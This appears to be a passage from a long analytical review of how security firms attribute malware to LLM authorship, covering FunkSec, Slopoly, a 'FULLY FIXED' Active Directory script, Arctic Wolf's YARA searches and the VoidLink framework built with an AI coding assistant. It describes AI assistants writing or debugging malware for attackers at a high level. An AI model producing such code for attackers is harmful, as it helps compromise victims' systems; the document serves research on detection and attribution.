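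On this reading, the warning comment is left over from a conversation, but it weakens the claim that the malware is "fully" AI-generated, because the most important function might have come from a public demonstration of the flaw, with the model writing the rest around it. A person could also have written the comment for a colleague.

Of the four companies, only Darktrace reports testing a script with detection software. Bill and Jones put "portions" of the script into GPTZero, a tool for recognising AI-written text, and report that it was "likely" the work of an LLM. They show the result in a screenshot but don't discuss the score, and news sites disagreed about what it meant. SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90-plus hosts* reports that GPTZero estimated the text was "at least 76% AI-generated", which treats the figure as a share of the script. SecurityBuzz's *How a Single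 AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet* gives it as a probability, "moderate confidence (76% chance)".

SecurityBuzz is closer to correct. GPTZero explains on a help page that the percentage is the tool's confidence in its classification of the whole text, not the proportion that AI wrote. On an older page, GPTZero says that a score of 90% means the tool is right 90% of the time on similar documents. By that rule, a score of 76% would mean about one error in four. The current help page gives an error rate of around 10% for "moderately confident" results, which doesn't fit neatly with that rule.

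Neither error rate can safely be applied to malware. The tool's training data consists mostly of English prose, and GPTZero warns that its detector can mistake "highly procedural text" for AI writing. Computer programs are highly procedural. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies in which GPTZero and similar detectors often failed on code, and say their own experiments support this.

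The GPTZero result also isn't independent of the other evidence. GPTZero recommends running its tool on the more descriptive portions of a text, which in a script are usually the comments. If Bill and Jones chose heavily commented portions, the result was probably based on the same sentences that had already made them suspicious. They don't say which portions they chose, or whether they tested any human-written exploit code for comparison.

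### The "FULLY FIXED" script

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* makes the most confident judgement of the four. It describes the script, whose title ends with "FULLY FIXED", as "undeniably AI-generated" and lists the evidence under the heading "smoking guns". Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates the analysis to 8 July 2026.

In the 3 June intrusion, an attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a PowerShell script to map the victim's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that tracks users, computers and permissions in an organisation's network. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in s5cmd, a legitimate tool for moving files to and from Amazon's cloud storage that criminals often use to steal data. The attacker then searched for more shared folders.

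The script is simpler than a backdoor because it runs once and takes no commands. It finds a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory, and exports lists of users, computers, groups and links to other networks. It then writes a summary as a web page and compresses everything into one file. Windows can log the text of PowerShell scripts as they run, and the analysts used those logs to rebuild the whole script. IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026) names the analysts as Jevon Ang and Dray Agha.

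#### The title

The full title is "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", where AD stands for Active Directory. Huntress says the title "strongly implies" that the attacker ran a model's code, pasted the errors back into the chat and eventually copied out a version that worked. This is a good explanation, because chatbots often announce corrected answers in similar language, and the title makes little sense unless an earlier version had failed and somebody was waiting for a better one.

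The script's title is odd for a private tool because it combines an advertisement with a note about a repair, and a programmer working alone would have little reason to write either so formally. But Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, goes too far in suggesting that a person writing their own tool would never choose such a title. People often label files "final" and "fixed", and those who share scripts online like to promise that they are "100% working".

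Even so, the title doesn't show who wrote the broken version. A person could have written a script that failed and asked a model to fix it. The model might then have returned a fully fixed version under this title, which would make the result AI-assisted. Huntress doesn't consider this possibility.

#### The placeholder server name

The "most glaring" evidence, in Huntress's view, is a fixed domain controller name that the attacker never changed. Huntress shows the line of code as an image, and Paganini gives the name as a machine called Server1 in a domain called HR. Huntress interprets this as an example that the model supplied and the attacker was supposed to replace. The mistake probably had no effect, since the script uses the name only if every other way of finding the domain controller fails.

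An unedited placeholder is good evidence that the person running the script didn't read it closely. It is weaker evidence that a model wrote the script, because human-written tutorials and sample scripts also use invented server names. The name could also have been real if the attacker had set up a test network with a machine called Server1, or had used an earlier version of the script against a victim with an HR domain. Such a generic name is more likely to be an invented example, but Huntress doesn't rule out any of these alternatives.

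The title is stronger evidence than the placeholder that a model wrote the script, because a sample script from a website could easily contain Server1 but would be much less likely to have a title describing it as fixed. Huntress ranks the two the other way round.

#### Fallbacks, colours and the summary page

The script tries four methods of finding the domain controller before it resorts to the fixed name, which Huntress counts as a fifth method. Huntress says a human would typically pick the best one or two, while a model told to make sure the script doesn't fail would include them all. That is plausible, but human attackers also have reason to include several methods, because they often run tools on networks they have never seen, and one of the methods needs an Active Directory add-on for PowerShell that many machines lack.

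The redundancy would look more like a model's work if it achieved nothing. Paganini's description suggests that the script later collects user records with a command from that same add-on. If so, on a machine without the add-on, the attacker would gain little from finding the domain controller by other means. Someone designing the whole script might have noticed this, while a model responding to one error message at a time could easily miss it. A careless human could miss it too, but this argument would be more specific than one based on the number of methods.

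The script also prints its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow. Huntress says LLMs tend to make such output look pretty, though its writer jokingly admits to doing the same. Administrators often colour their scripts' output so that errors stand out, so colour alone doesn't show that an LLM wrote the script. The summary page is a little more unusual, since a thief needs the data more than a presentable report about it, but Huntress says only that the model "likely" added it without being asked.

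Paganini also cites the file name, Untitled1.ps1, and says it results from copying code from a chat window and saving it without renaming the file. Microsoft's PowerShell editor gives new files this name, so somebody could have pasted the code from a chatbot or a website, or typed it in the editor.

#### Whether the attacker made it

Even if a model wrote the script, the attacker may not have prompted it. The title mentions nothing criminal, and an administrator might need an inventory of users, computers and groups. The coloured progress messages and the summary page would also make sense in an administrator's tool. Somebody could have made the script with a chatbot for ordinary work and shared it online, and the attacker could have found it there.

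Huntress says the script "has never existed before", but describes no search that would establish this. Whether the script is new matters for Huntress's wider argument that AI lets mediocre attackers make their own tools. The script also can't show whether anyone got past a model's safeguards, because a request for an Active Directory inventory need not look malicious.

### Tidy code and leftovers of a conversation

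Some traits in these cases point to a model more directly than others. Anyone who writes code carefully can produce comments, clear names, separate sections and coloured output. Text left over from a conversation is more direct evidence, because it makes sense mainly as part of an exchange between somebody who wanted code and whoever supplied it. The best examples are the KONNI comment and the "FULLY FIXED" title.

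| Case | Company's wording | Possible leftovers of a conversation | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HP Wolf Security, AsyncRAT scripts | "highly likely" | None reported | A code excerpt; the report lists no file hashes |
| Check Point Research, KONNI backdoor | "strongly indicates AI-assisted development" | A comment about "your" project identifier | Excerpts and the hashes of 14 scripts |
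| Bill and Jones, honeypot script | "fully AI-generated" | The warning not to modify a function; perhaps the disclaimer | Excerpts and two hashes |
| Huntress, Active Directory script | "undeniably AI-generated" | The title; perhaps the server name | The full reconstructed script |
| IBM X-Force, Slopoly | "likely AI-generated" | Perhaps the word "polymorphic" | An excerpt and a redacted copy |

A leftover is stronger evidence because it has fewer human explanations. It suggests that the user didn't write the script. The writer could still be human, such as a malware seller, a colleague or a stranger on a forum. But for a small script in 2026, a chatbot is a very likely candidate, since asking one is easier than finding a person willing to keep correcting the code.

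Leftovers are less useful for judging how much of a script the model wrote. The KONNI comment concerns one value, the warning in Darktrace's script may apply to code from elsewhere, and a person may have written the original version of a "fully fixed" script. General tidiness can help here, since a model is more likely to have written most of a script that has both a clear leftover and the same style of comments throughout. Without a leftover, tidiness is much weaker evidence, because a careful human could have written the whole script.

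Slopoly's main sign of AI generation is its tidiness. X-Force reports no comment that addresses a user, no unedited placeholder and no announcement of a repair. The closest thing is the false description "polymorphic", which doesn't address anyone or refer to an earlier version. On the published evidence, Slopoly is a weaker case for AI generation than the KONNI backdoor or the "FULLY FIXED" script. It is probably a somewhat stronger case than HP's scripts, because HP reported no comparable false description.

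The lack of obvious chatbot leftovers is weak evidence that a person wrote Slopoly. Someone can delete a title or a comment in seconds, and many chatbot answers contain no such leftovers. X-Force's redactions may also have removed something relevant. X-Force's "likely" seems sensible compared with the "highly likely" used for HP's scripts, where the evidence was no better.

With the full text of the "FULLY FIXED" script, researchers could search code published before chatbots became popular for the title, the server name and distinctive lines. If they found a match, part of the script would have a human source. They could also ask several models for a harmless Active Directory inventory script, report an error or two back to them, and see whether they produced similar titles and summary pages. The hashes for the KONNI and Darktrace files help only researchers who can get copies from a malware-sharing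 service.

These cases can't show that X-Force's method works, even though the companies cite many of the same traits, because none of them later learned who had written its script. The judgements also aren't entirely independent, because HP published its list of signs in 2024, and analysts who know that list will look for the same signs and write about the scripts that have them. AI-written malware without comments would tend to escape notice, as would heavily commented malware that a person wrote before anyone thought to suspect a model. A search of thousands of files for the same traits, such as the security company Arctic Wolf's, avoids some of this selection because the analysts don't start with a single script that already looks suspicious.

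## FunkSec: build speed and language as evidence

Several companies have judged that an LLM helped write the FunkSec ransomware. Unlike X-Force in the Slopoly case, they had other writing by the people behind the malware and the group's own statements about using AI. FunkSec was a small group that launched its leak site in December 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that month, more than any other ransomware gang. It sometimes demanded ransoms as low as $10,000. Its developer wrote the ransomware, also known as FunkLocker, in the programming language Rust and distributed it as a compiled program.

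Check Point Research first made the claim about AI in *FunkSec*, published on 10 January 2025. Its analysts concluded that the developer was probably an inexperienced malware author in Algeria who had used AI to make up for a lack of skill.

### Perfect comments and basic English

The main evidence was a mismatch between the language in FunkSec's code and the group's writing elsewhere. FunkSec gave away several tools, including a Python script for flooding websites with traffic. Check Point Research found extensive comments in "perfect English" in these scripts, although the group wrote "very basic English" elsewhere. The analysts saw similar patterns in part of the ransomware's source code, which someone in Algeria, probably the author, uploaded to VirusTotal on 15 December. Bitdefender's *FunkSec* also contrasts concise comments in the code with "disfluent" language on the group's site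 and forum.

Comments in perfect English are better evidence than extensive comments alone, because a person who struggles with English can't easily write them. Whoever wrote the forum posts therefore probably didn't write the comments without help.

FunkSec had several members, and one with better English than the others could still have written the comments. The developer could also have copied commented code from public projects, or written the comments in French or Arabic and run them through a translation tool, in which case software would have produced the English but not the code. Copying from unrelated projects is less likely if the same style of comment appears in both the Python tools and the Rust code, as Bitdefender suggests.

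The mismatch is also weak direct evidence about the program that FunkSec used on its victims, because compiling removes comments. The December source file was a simplified prototype that encrypted files with RSA and AES, while the compiled sample that Check Point Research analysed used ChaCha20. So the developer had replaced at least the encryption by then, and the comments in the prototype can't show who wrote the replacement.

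X-Force reports no comparison like this for Slopoly. It would need something else written by Slopoly's developer, whom nobody has identified.

Other companies added signs that don't depend on the quality of the English. Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025) cites comments such as "placeholder for actual check", commands for different operating systems that don't fit together, and modules that the code includes but never uses. The placeholder is the most telling of these because chatbots often leave part of a program unfinished with a note about what should go there, though programmers leave similar notes. The unused modules resemble Slopoly's unused Jitter function. Kaspersky explains them in much the same way, as leftovers from an LLM combining pieces of code, but people leave unused code behind too.

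The compiled program was also very repetitive. For example, it called the routine for encrypting a folder and its subfolders from five different places. Check Point Research found this striking but didn't list it as a sign of AI. Bitdefender did, reasoning that the group had used AI-written code without testing it properly. Inexperience alone would explain the repetition just as well.

### What the group said about AI

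FunkSec openly promoted AI tools. It released a chatbot for malicious uses, built on the Miniapps platform, and Bitdefender reports that members who paid $100 got access to a "ChatGPT tool". The group also published an AI system's interpretation of its ransomware code, which Check Point Research thinks it probably got by giving the system the source code. These facts make it more likely that the developer also used AI for programming, but the interpretation is not proof, because an AI system can describe code that a person wrote.

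Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told the business magazine Raconteur that the person behind the ransomware had told the company's researchers about using generative AI. This person claimed to be "a developer and not a coder", which Shykevich took to mean someone who understands programming and knows what the malware should do, but relies on "a combination of generative AI and other people" to make it.

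FunkSec's claims about itself aren't reliable, however. It recycled data from older leaks to look more successful, and a reputation for using AI could have been part of its marketing. Its members also disagreed in public about AI's role. Bitdefender describes a January 2025 forum post in which a member called Sentap dismissed as nonsense the idea that the ransomware was "whipped up by AI". In *Decrypted*, an analysis for the company that owns Avast antivirus, Zezula (2025) reports the group's own estimate that AI contributed about 20% of its operations. Those operations also included work such as writing phishing messages, so the figure isn't AI's share of the code.

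These accounts are compatible if a person developed the ransomware with a lot of help from an LLM. That would make it AI-assisted malware, the term Check Point Research mostly uses.

### Seven builds in six days

In its August 2026 study, Unit 42 also cited build speed as evidence of LLM use. It found seven variants of FunkSec with compile dates from 1 to 6 January 2025. They contained traces of at least four project names: "dev", "funksec", "darkzone" and "darkfunk". Unit 42 says this pace "suggests LLM-assisted development", because producing a new variant with an LLM is more like writing a prompt than running a software project.

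The number of builds is very weak evidence by itself. Programmers often compile a program many times a day, and changing one setting is enough to produce a file with a different hash. A person could easily make seven builds in six days without writing much new code.

FunkSec's developer also had ordinary reasons to keep rebuilding the program. One was probably to avoid antivirus software. Check Point Research found that most versions were uploaded to VirusTotal from Algeria, likely by the author, and the group boasted that only three antivirus engines detected version 1.5. The program also needed fixing. Zezula says the samples mostly fail to work. Pasca (2025), in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, found that version 1.5 encrypts no files if it can't download a picture for the victim's desktop.

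The argument therefore depends on how much changed between builds, which Unit 42 doesn't measure. Unit 42 says the variants share a codebase and use similar techniques to avoid detection, so the changes may have been small. Bitdefender lists only version 1, an intermediate version and version 1.5 before version 2.0 came out in February, so several of the January builds were probably minor revisions of the same version.

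At least one feature did change. Eldritch, in *FunkSec's FunkLocker*, describes January builds that won't run on a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer analysts use to study malware. Eldritch also tested a sample found in late July that lacked this check, and couldn't tell whether it was older or newer. The sample is among the FunkSec files in Unit 42's study, and its hash is in the list that Check Point Research published on 10 January, so the sample existed by then. The developer therefore seems to have made builds with and without the check within a short period.

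That still isn't much work. According to Pasca, version 1.5 looks for running processes from virtualisation software such as VMware. A competent programmer could probably add this check in an afternoon. Replacing the prototype's encryption was a larger job, but the developer used an existing Rust library for ChaCha20. Zezula dates the first known compiled sample to 31 December, about two weeks after the prototype was uploaded. A person could have made the switch in that time without an LLM.

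Speed would be better evidence if a beginner had produced large amounts of new, working code every day. Check Point Research nearly makes this argument when it contrasts the rapid development with the author's "apparent lack of technical expertise". But some of the evidence of inexperience comes from El_Farado, a member who asked basic hacking questions on a forum and promoted the group. El_Farado may not have written any of the ransomware, and Shykevich's remark about "other people" suggests that the developer had help. Analysts with the files could compare successive builds function by function to see how much code was new each day. They could not do this for Slopoly, because X-Force recovered only one copy.

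Unit 42's count also seems to be off by one. Its text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight, and the study's total of 12 samples on customer machines requires all eight. The extra file may have a compile date outside the six days. Malware Analysis Space's *FunkSec Ransomware and Rust Reverse Analysis* (2025) describes a sample stamped 31 December 2024, but it isn't clear whether this is the same file. An eighth build would hardly affect the argument about speed.

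More importantly, all eight files were already in the list that Check Point Research published with its judgement that FunkSec was AI-assisted. Unit 42 collected its samples partly from published research, so FunkSec was probably in the study because other analysts had already connected it with AI. The study therefore can't count as an independent discovery of AI-written ransomware.

### The limits of the 405 samples

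Of the 405 samples in the study, Unit 42 found 12 on its customers' machines between December 2024 and June 2025, and eight of those were FunkSec. The other four show how broad the study's criteria were. One was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, far more than any other sample. Another, a malicious file posing as part of a Chinese security product, was included because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded lures. Neither was included because of evidence that an LLM wrote its code, so the 12 samples can't all be counted as AI-written.

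The study also can't show what share of all malware LLMs write. Unit 42 started with samples that already had some connection to AI, so it would have missed AI-written malware that nobody had recognised. Anything released after June 2025 could not have been among the 12, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 samples were that recent. Its finding that about 97% exist only in test environments and on VirusTotal may therefore partly reflect when the samples were released.

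Unit 42 says that many of the research samples contain "verbose debug logging that no operational threat actor would leave enabled". This is too strong as a general rule, since Slopoly kept a detailed log during a real intrusion. FunkSec version 1.5 also prints "Copied to USB:" as it copies itself to other drives, according to Pasca. Verbose output is a reasonable sign that a program is unfinished or under test, but people and LLMs can both write unfinished programs.

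### AI-written scripts in ransomware cases

Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is probably the incident report that Mühr cited as showing a similar trend to Slopoly. It draws on more than 750 cases that Unit 42 handled between October 2024 and September 2025.

In one ransomware case, the investigators recovered scripts that the attackers used to install malware, move between machines and weaken security software. Several features were "consistent with AI-assisted development", including unusually thorough comments, variants made from a template, and fallback logic, which tries another method if one fails. Unit 42 says the scripts let the attackers work with "machine-like execution across hundreds of systems", but any good automation script can do that, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

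This case makes X-Force's finding a little more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Unit 42's cases ended before the Slopoly attack in early 2026, so the scripts came from a different intrusion. Unit 42 doesn't name the gang or publish the scripts, and it relies partly on thorough comments, as X-Force did. If such comments are a misleading sign, both companies could have made the same mistake. The case also doesn't show how common such scripts are, because Unit 42 says it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends.

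The same report describes a case with better evidence, though it didn't involve ransomware. A forensic investigation showed that an insider had used their company's own AI assistant to write and debug a script for a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops working. The investigators could examine how the insider had used the assistant, so they didn't have to infer its role from the style of the code.

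Andy Piazza, a senior director on Unit 42's threat intelligence staff, says that attackers are testing malware written with AI, but that media coverage makes such campaigns look more common than they are. His comments appear in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a follow-up to the incident report.

There is also more direct evidence that ransomware gangs use chatbots for programming. *Beyond the Hype*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, cites leaked internal chats in which members of the BlackBasta gang discussed using ChatGPT to debug persistence tools. The chats make it more plausible that another gang would ask an LLM for help with a backdoor. But debugging is only AI assistance, and X-Force makes the stronger claim that Slopoly was likely AI-generated.

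## Arctic Wolf: searching 22,331 files for signs of AI authorship

The security company Arctic Wolf looked for AI-written malware on a much larger scale. Its researchers wrote search rules based on code traits and ran them over several malware repositories. Between February 2025 and February 2026, they found 22,331 different files that matched. Arctic Wolf concludes that attackers now routinely use AI to help develop malware.

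### What the rules search for

Analysts use YARA rules to search large file collections for particular text or structure. Each rule lists text or byte sequences and sets a condition for a match, such as "at least two of these phrases". Scanning software can quickly check millions of files against a rule, but it reports only whether each file matches, and an analyst still has to work out why the text is there.

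Arctic Wolf lists ten rules by name, with a short description of each and its share of matches. It doesn't publish the patterns.

| What the rule searches for | Share of matches | Value as evidence that an LLM wrote the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji in batch files and similar scripts | 30% | Weak |
| LLM-generated Python packed with PyInstaller | 18% | Unclear, since the description names no trait |
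| Emoji in any other program code | 9% | Weak |
| Calls to an LLM while the program runs | 8% | None |
| Access keys for AI services | 7% | None |
| Leftover model text and disclaimers | 5% | Strong or weak, depending on the text |
| More comments than code in batch files | 5% | Weak |
| Remote access trojans for Microsoft's .NET with signs of LLM generation | 4% | Unclear |
| LLM-generated malware for cloud and Linux machines | 3% | Unclear |
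| PowerShell in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals | 1% | Unclear |

The shares add up to only 90%, so there were probably other rules. For example, Arctic Wolf says the files included "DeepSeek-derived artifacts", but none of the ten rule names refers to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

The two emoji rules account for 39% of the matches. Batch files are scripts for the Windows command prompt, which has long displayed emoji badly, so someone typing one by hand has some reason to avoid them. Chatbots often add ticks and warning signs to progress messages. But people use emoji too, especially in malware that sends stolen data to a chat service such as Discord or Telegram. Arctic Wolf found emoji in the comments of many samples linked to Brazil and other Portuguese speakers, which could equally be a habit of those authors or a sign that they use AI more. Marcus Hutchins, who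 found emoji revealing in one group's code, could also read the rest of that code, whereas a YARA rule detects only the characters.

The comment rule, which requires a file to contain more comments than code, is more exact than IBM X-Force's "extensive". But many batch files are only a few lines long, so a short human-written script with instructions at the top could also meet it.

The PyInstaller rule produced 18% of the matches, but Arctic Wolf doesn't say which signs the rule relies on, and it is hard to see how it works. PyInstaller packs a Python program into a single file that runs on machines without Python. It normally stores the program in compiled and compressed form without comments, so the most familiar signs of an LLM are gone. Some names and messages survive, but the scanner can read them only if someone unpacks the file first.

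The rule for leftover text covers both stray sentences from a chatbot's answer, which would be strong evidence that a model was involved, and disclaimers like the one in Darktrace's script, which are much weaker evidence. Arctic Wolf doesn't report how much of the 5% comes from each.

### Rules that detect calls to a model

Two of the rules look for AI-integrated malware. One searches for code that contacts an AI service, and the other searches for API keys, the password-like codes that identify a customer to such a service. A match with either rule doesn't show whether a human or an AI wrote the file. Unit 42 made this point about the malware that requests the names of evasion techniques from GPT-3.5 Turbo, describing its author as "human or otherwise".

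A key doesn't show that a file is malicious. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne used similar rules to search a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*). Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025). The SentinelOne team therefore also searched for the prompts that programs send to a model, and used an LLM to pick out those with a malicious purpose. Arctic Wolf describes no such step for its keys. It searched malware repositories, which should contain fewer harmless programs, but it doesn't name the repositories or explain how it confirmed that the files were malicious.

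### Markers left by DeepSeek

Arctic Wolf's best evidence is the markers of the form "[citation:N]", where N is a number, that it found in the comments and code of some malware. DeepSeek's R1 model leaves these markers behind. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot can search the web before answering.

NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), a page about a later version of R1, reproduces the instructions that cause this. DeepSeek's software gives the model numbered search results and a request to cite them as "[citation:X]" in the relevant part of the answer. If the answer is a program, the model may put the markers in the code. A person has no reason to type such a marker into a script. Outside a comment, the marker would usually cause an error, so its presence also suggests that someone copied the answer without reading it closely.

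Arctic Wolf rightly considers these markers one of the strongest signals in its data. Unlike emoji, they also help identify the model. But DeepSeek published both the instructions and the model, so another company's service could produce the same markers, perhaps with a different model. The markers also show that the answer drew on web pages, so the code beside a marker could closely follow something a person had published. Arctic Wolf calls their presence "occasional" but doesn't say how many files contained them.

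#### Filenames beginning "deepseek_"

The other strong sign is a filename beginning "deepseek_". Arctic Wolf found this prefix on more than half of the samples in a hand-reviewed subset, and thinks the attackers kept the names the chatbot gave to exported files.

This is probably right. HKMU's *DeepSeek*, a university guide to the chatbot, mentions a download button for generated code. A record from ANY.RUN (2026), a service for opening suspicious files and links on a disposable machine, shows what such a download looks like. On 21 February 2026, somebody used it to open a shared DeepSeek conversation, then ran a file from the Downloads folder called "deepseek_batch_20260221_a8d0e2.bat". The name combines the product, the type of script, that day's date and what looks like a random code, which few people would think to do themselves.

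Even so, the name shows only that the file came from the chatbot's website. The user could have pasted in their own script and asked for one correction. Users can also share conversations, so the person who downloads a file may not have asked for it.

Attackers also use the names of AI tools as bait. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes fake DeepSeek websites that offered a malicious archive called "deep-seek-installation.zip". SecurityWeek reports on malicious Python packages that posed as DeepSeek software and were downloaded more than 200 times. The security company Positive Technologies concluded that an AI assistant had helped write the script in those packages, but it based this on the script's explanatory comments, not the name. Bait usually looks like a product or an installer, so the full pattern with a date and a code is much better evidence than the prefix alone, which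 is all Arctic Wolf reports.

Its main example, a program called deepseek_rootkit, doesn't have the full pattern. This Python worm breaks into badly secured servers and mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The name DeepSeek also appears in its log messages, installation paths and update addresses, which Arctic Wolf takes as a sign that the model generated the whole program. It is hard to see how downloading the code could have added all these references by accident. A model may have written them, but a person could also have named the worm after a popular AI product, as a joke or to make its files look harmless on a server.

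### The 92 scripts and the 1.4%

Arctic Wolf's analysts chose 92 scripts, about 0.4% of the files, for close reading. They wanted examples of each main scripting language, of new behaviour, and of "distinctive attribution markers". These criteria are sensible for learning how criminals use AI, but they make the 92 scripts unrepresentative. Selecting for distinctive markers may explain why so many of the scripts had DeepSeek's name on them, and the proportion could be far lower in the full collection.

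The same problem affects the claim that DeepSeek was a prevalent tool among these malware authors. Use of a chatbot is easy to count when it puts its name on downloaded files, but the comparison would miss code copied from a chatbot that leaves no name, however popular that chatbot was.

A random sample of the 22,331 files would have been more useful for checking the rules. Analysts could have recorded how many files had convincing evidence of an LLM, how many had only an emoji, and how many weren't malware. Arctic Wolf doesn't give this breakdown even for the 92. It assigns an "AI role" to each of 14 malware families, but the role for Somalifuscator, a program that installs other malware, is "Third-party obfuscation tooling", which isn't a use of AI. Another family, Nuclear YARA Trigger, is a tool for testing security software.

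The close reading showed that AI's share of the work varied. NyxStealer, a password stealer that its developers sell to other criminals, went through six generations. Arctic Wolf sees signs of an LLM in its basic structure and of deliberate human work in its later refinement. That would make it AI-assisted malware in the sense used here, although Arctic Wolf elsewhere calls the whole collection "AI-generated malware".

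About 1.4% of the files, or just over 300, had links to known targeted attacks, known attackers or financially motivated criminal groups. Arctic Wolf says the overwhelming majority came from "unknown or lower-skill actors". Unknown and lower-skill are very different categories, since a file may have no known author only because nobody has investigated it. The 1.4% figure still suggests that Slopoly is unusual, because few of the files that researchers suspect are AI-written are linked to an established ransomware group.

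### No test on human-written code

Arctic Wolf gives no false-positive rate, the share of human-written files that its rules wrongly match. Researchers who build detectors for AI-written code usually measure this rate. Without it, the count of 22,331 rule matches can't be converted into a number of AI-written files.

Even a low rate of emoji use in human-written scripts could matter, because repositories are so large. If they had received a million human-written scripts that year and 1% contained an emoji, the emoji rules would have produced 10,000 false matches, more than the roughly 8,700 matches they produced in total. These inputs are hypothetical, and readers can't replace them with real ones because Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many files it searched.

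A fairly simple test would be to run the same rules over files from 2020, since malware repositories keep old files. Almost everything from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, was written by people, so the results would show how often the rules match human work. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because people's use of emoji may have changed since then, but a rule that matched thousands of old files would clearly be unreliable.

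Some of the matching files may also be harmless. Arctic Wolf reports that 39% had no detections from signature-based antivirus products when it collected them, and interprets this as a sign of evasion or newly written code, but a harmless script would have no detections either. Harmless scripts can easily end up in a collection of suspicious files. For instance, ANY.RUN gave the DeepSeek session a verdict of "Malicious activity", but the only behaviour it listed as malicious was that the browser had started the Windows command prompt, which happens whenever someone opens a downloaded batch file from the browser.

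The monthly figures are also weak evidence that DeepSeek caused a surge. Arctic Wolf counted 155 submissions in February 2025 and 1,441 in March, and describes a "dramatic step-change" within weeks of R1's release. But its table has no months from before the release. At March's rate, 155 files would arrive in just over three days, so the collection may have begun near the end of February. After March, the numbers rose to 2,454 in August and then fluctuated without steady growth.

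The count is also weak evidence of how many files were used in attacks. Unit 42 found hardly any of its AI-related samples on customers' machines, and many of the others had been uploaded only once, by a security company or university. Arctic Wolf reports no comparable check. Its total is not a count of separate programs either, because every copy made with a builder would count as a distinct file.

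### Would the rules have found Slopoly?

Judging by its published description, Slopoly might not have matched any of the ten rules. It is a PowerShell script, so the rules for batch files, packed Python, .NET and Linux malware don't apply. It doesn't call a model, and IBM X-Force mentions no emoji or leftover chatbot text. Arctic Wolf was looking for traits like Slopoly's many comments, but the rule that compares comments with code seems to cover only batch files. The WormGPT rule is for PowerShell and could conceivably match, but its description is too vague to tell.

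If an LLM did write Slopoly, this means the rules can miss AI-written malware as well as match human-written files, so the number of AI-written files in the repositories could be higher or lower than 22,331.

The traits X-Force found most interesting are hard to express as a YARA rule. A rule can find the word "polymorphic", but an analyst has to read the script to tell whether it really changes its own code. Arctic Wolf's manual review found a similar mismatch in deepseek_rootkit, whose bugs leave it without a working rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Other samples failed immediately because they tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. These cases make it more plausible that LLM-written malware often claims abilities it lacks, but they don't show that it does so more often than malware written by inexperienced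 people, who also exaggerate and make mistakes.

X-Force reports neither of the strong signs of AI authorship, a citation marker or a filename from a chatbot. A filename probably wouldn't have survived, because the builder appears to have created each copy of Slopoly and would have given it a new name. A citation marker could have survived in a comment, but it would have been there only if the developer had used DeepSeek's web search or a service with the same instructions. The absence of both signs is therefore very weak evidence against AI authorship. It helps explain why X-Force couldn't name the model, since many models produce code with comments, logging and clear variable names.

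## VoidLink and the Talos prompt logs: evidence from the development process

A finished malware file contains only traces of how it was made, but investigators sometimes also obtain plans, prompts or chat logs from the people who developed or used it. The fullest published set of such records comes from VoidLink, a malware framework for keeping hidden access to Linux servers, especially cloud servers. Analysts first thought it was the work of skilled developers and changed their minds only after finding the developer's own files.

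### VoidLink's apparent professionalism

Check Point Research found a small group of unfamiliar Linux programs in December 2025. Its *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, describes a framework with 37 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords and wiping logs. The framework also had several rootkits and a web control panel with its own builder. Its core was written in Zig, a fairly uncommon programming language. The analysts credited "the developers" with strong technical skills in several languages and didn't mention AI.

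Check Point Research had already noticed some features that would later fit AI authorship, but interpreted them differently. They thought the thorough documentation suggested a commercial product, and that the rapid changes between samples showed a push towards real-world use. Their appendix lists a plugin that they say wouldn't work because it was compiled for Mac rather than Linux and contained unused code. They drew no conclusion from this, whereas IBM X-Force treated an unused function in Slopoly as a sign of LLM use.

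### The exposed directory

A week later, Check Point Research published a very different account. *VoidLink* (2026), dated 20 January, concludes that AI wrote the malware "almost entirely", probably under one person's direction. The developer had left a directory open on a server, and it contained source code, planning documents and files made by an AI coding tool called TRAE.

TRAE is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. It automatically saves helper files that preserve parts of the user's instructions. One of these files, written in Chinese, shows that the developer began by asking for a plan rather than code. The developer told the assistant to read an existing architecture document, break the design into components, relate them to a small existing codebase and produce a roadmap.

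The earliest VoidLink plan, dated 27 November 2025, set out 20 weeks of work for three teams: one writing the core in Zig, one the attack tools in C and one the server software in Go. Other documents covered coding standards, message formats and test results, and the whole project was presented as taking 30 weeks. The teams were probably fictional. Check Point Research became suspicious because it had watched the malware grow much faster than the schedule allowed.

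The analysts compared the coding standards in the planning documents with the recovered source code. The two matched so closely that the analysts had little doubt the developer's code followed the standards. Without that match, the planning documents would show only that somebody had asked an AI to plan a project. The match is good evidence that the plan guided the code, but weaker evidence that a model wrote it, because human programmers also follow written standards.

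The analysts didn't have the full conversation between the developer and the assistant, so they couldn't trace each piece of code to a request. Their conclusion that the malware was written "almost entirely" by AI is therefore still an inference, though much better supported than any based on style. The records could in principle be fake, but it is hard to see why a developer would plant them on a server that outsiders weren't supposed to read.

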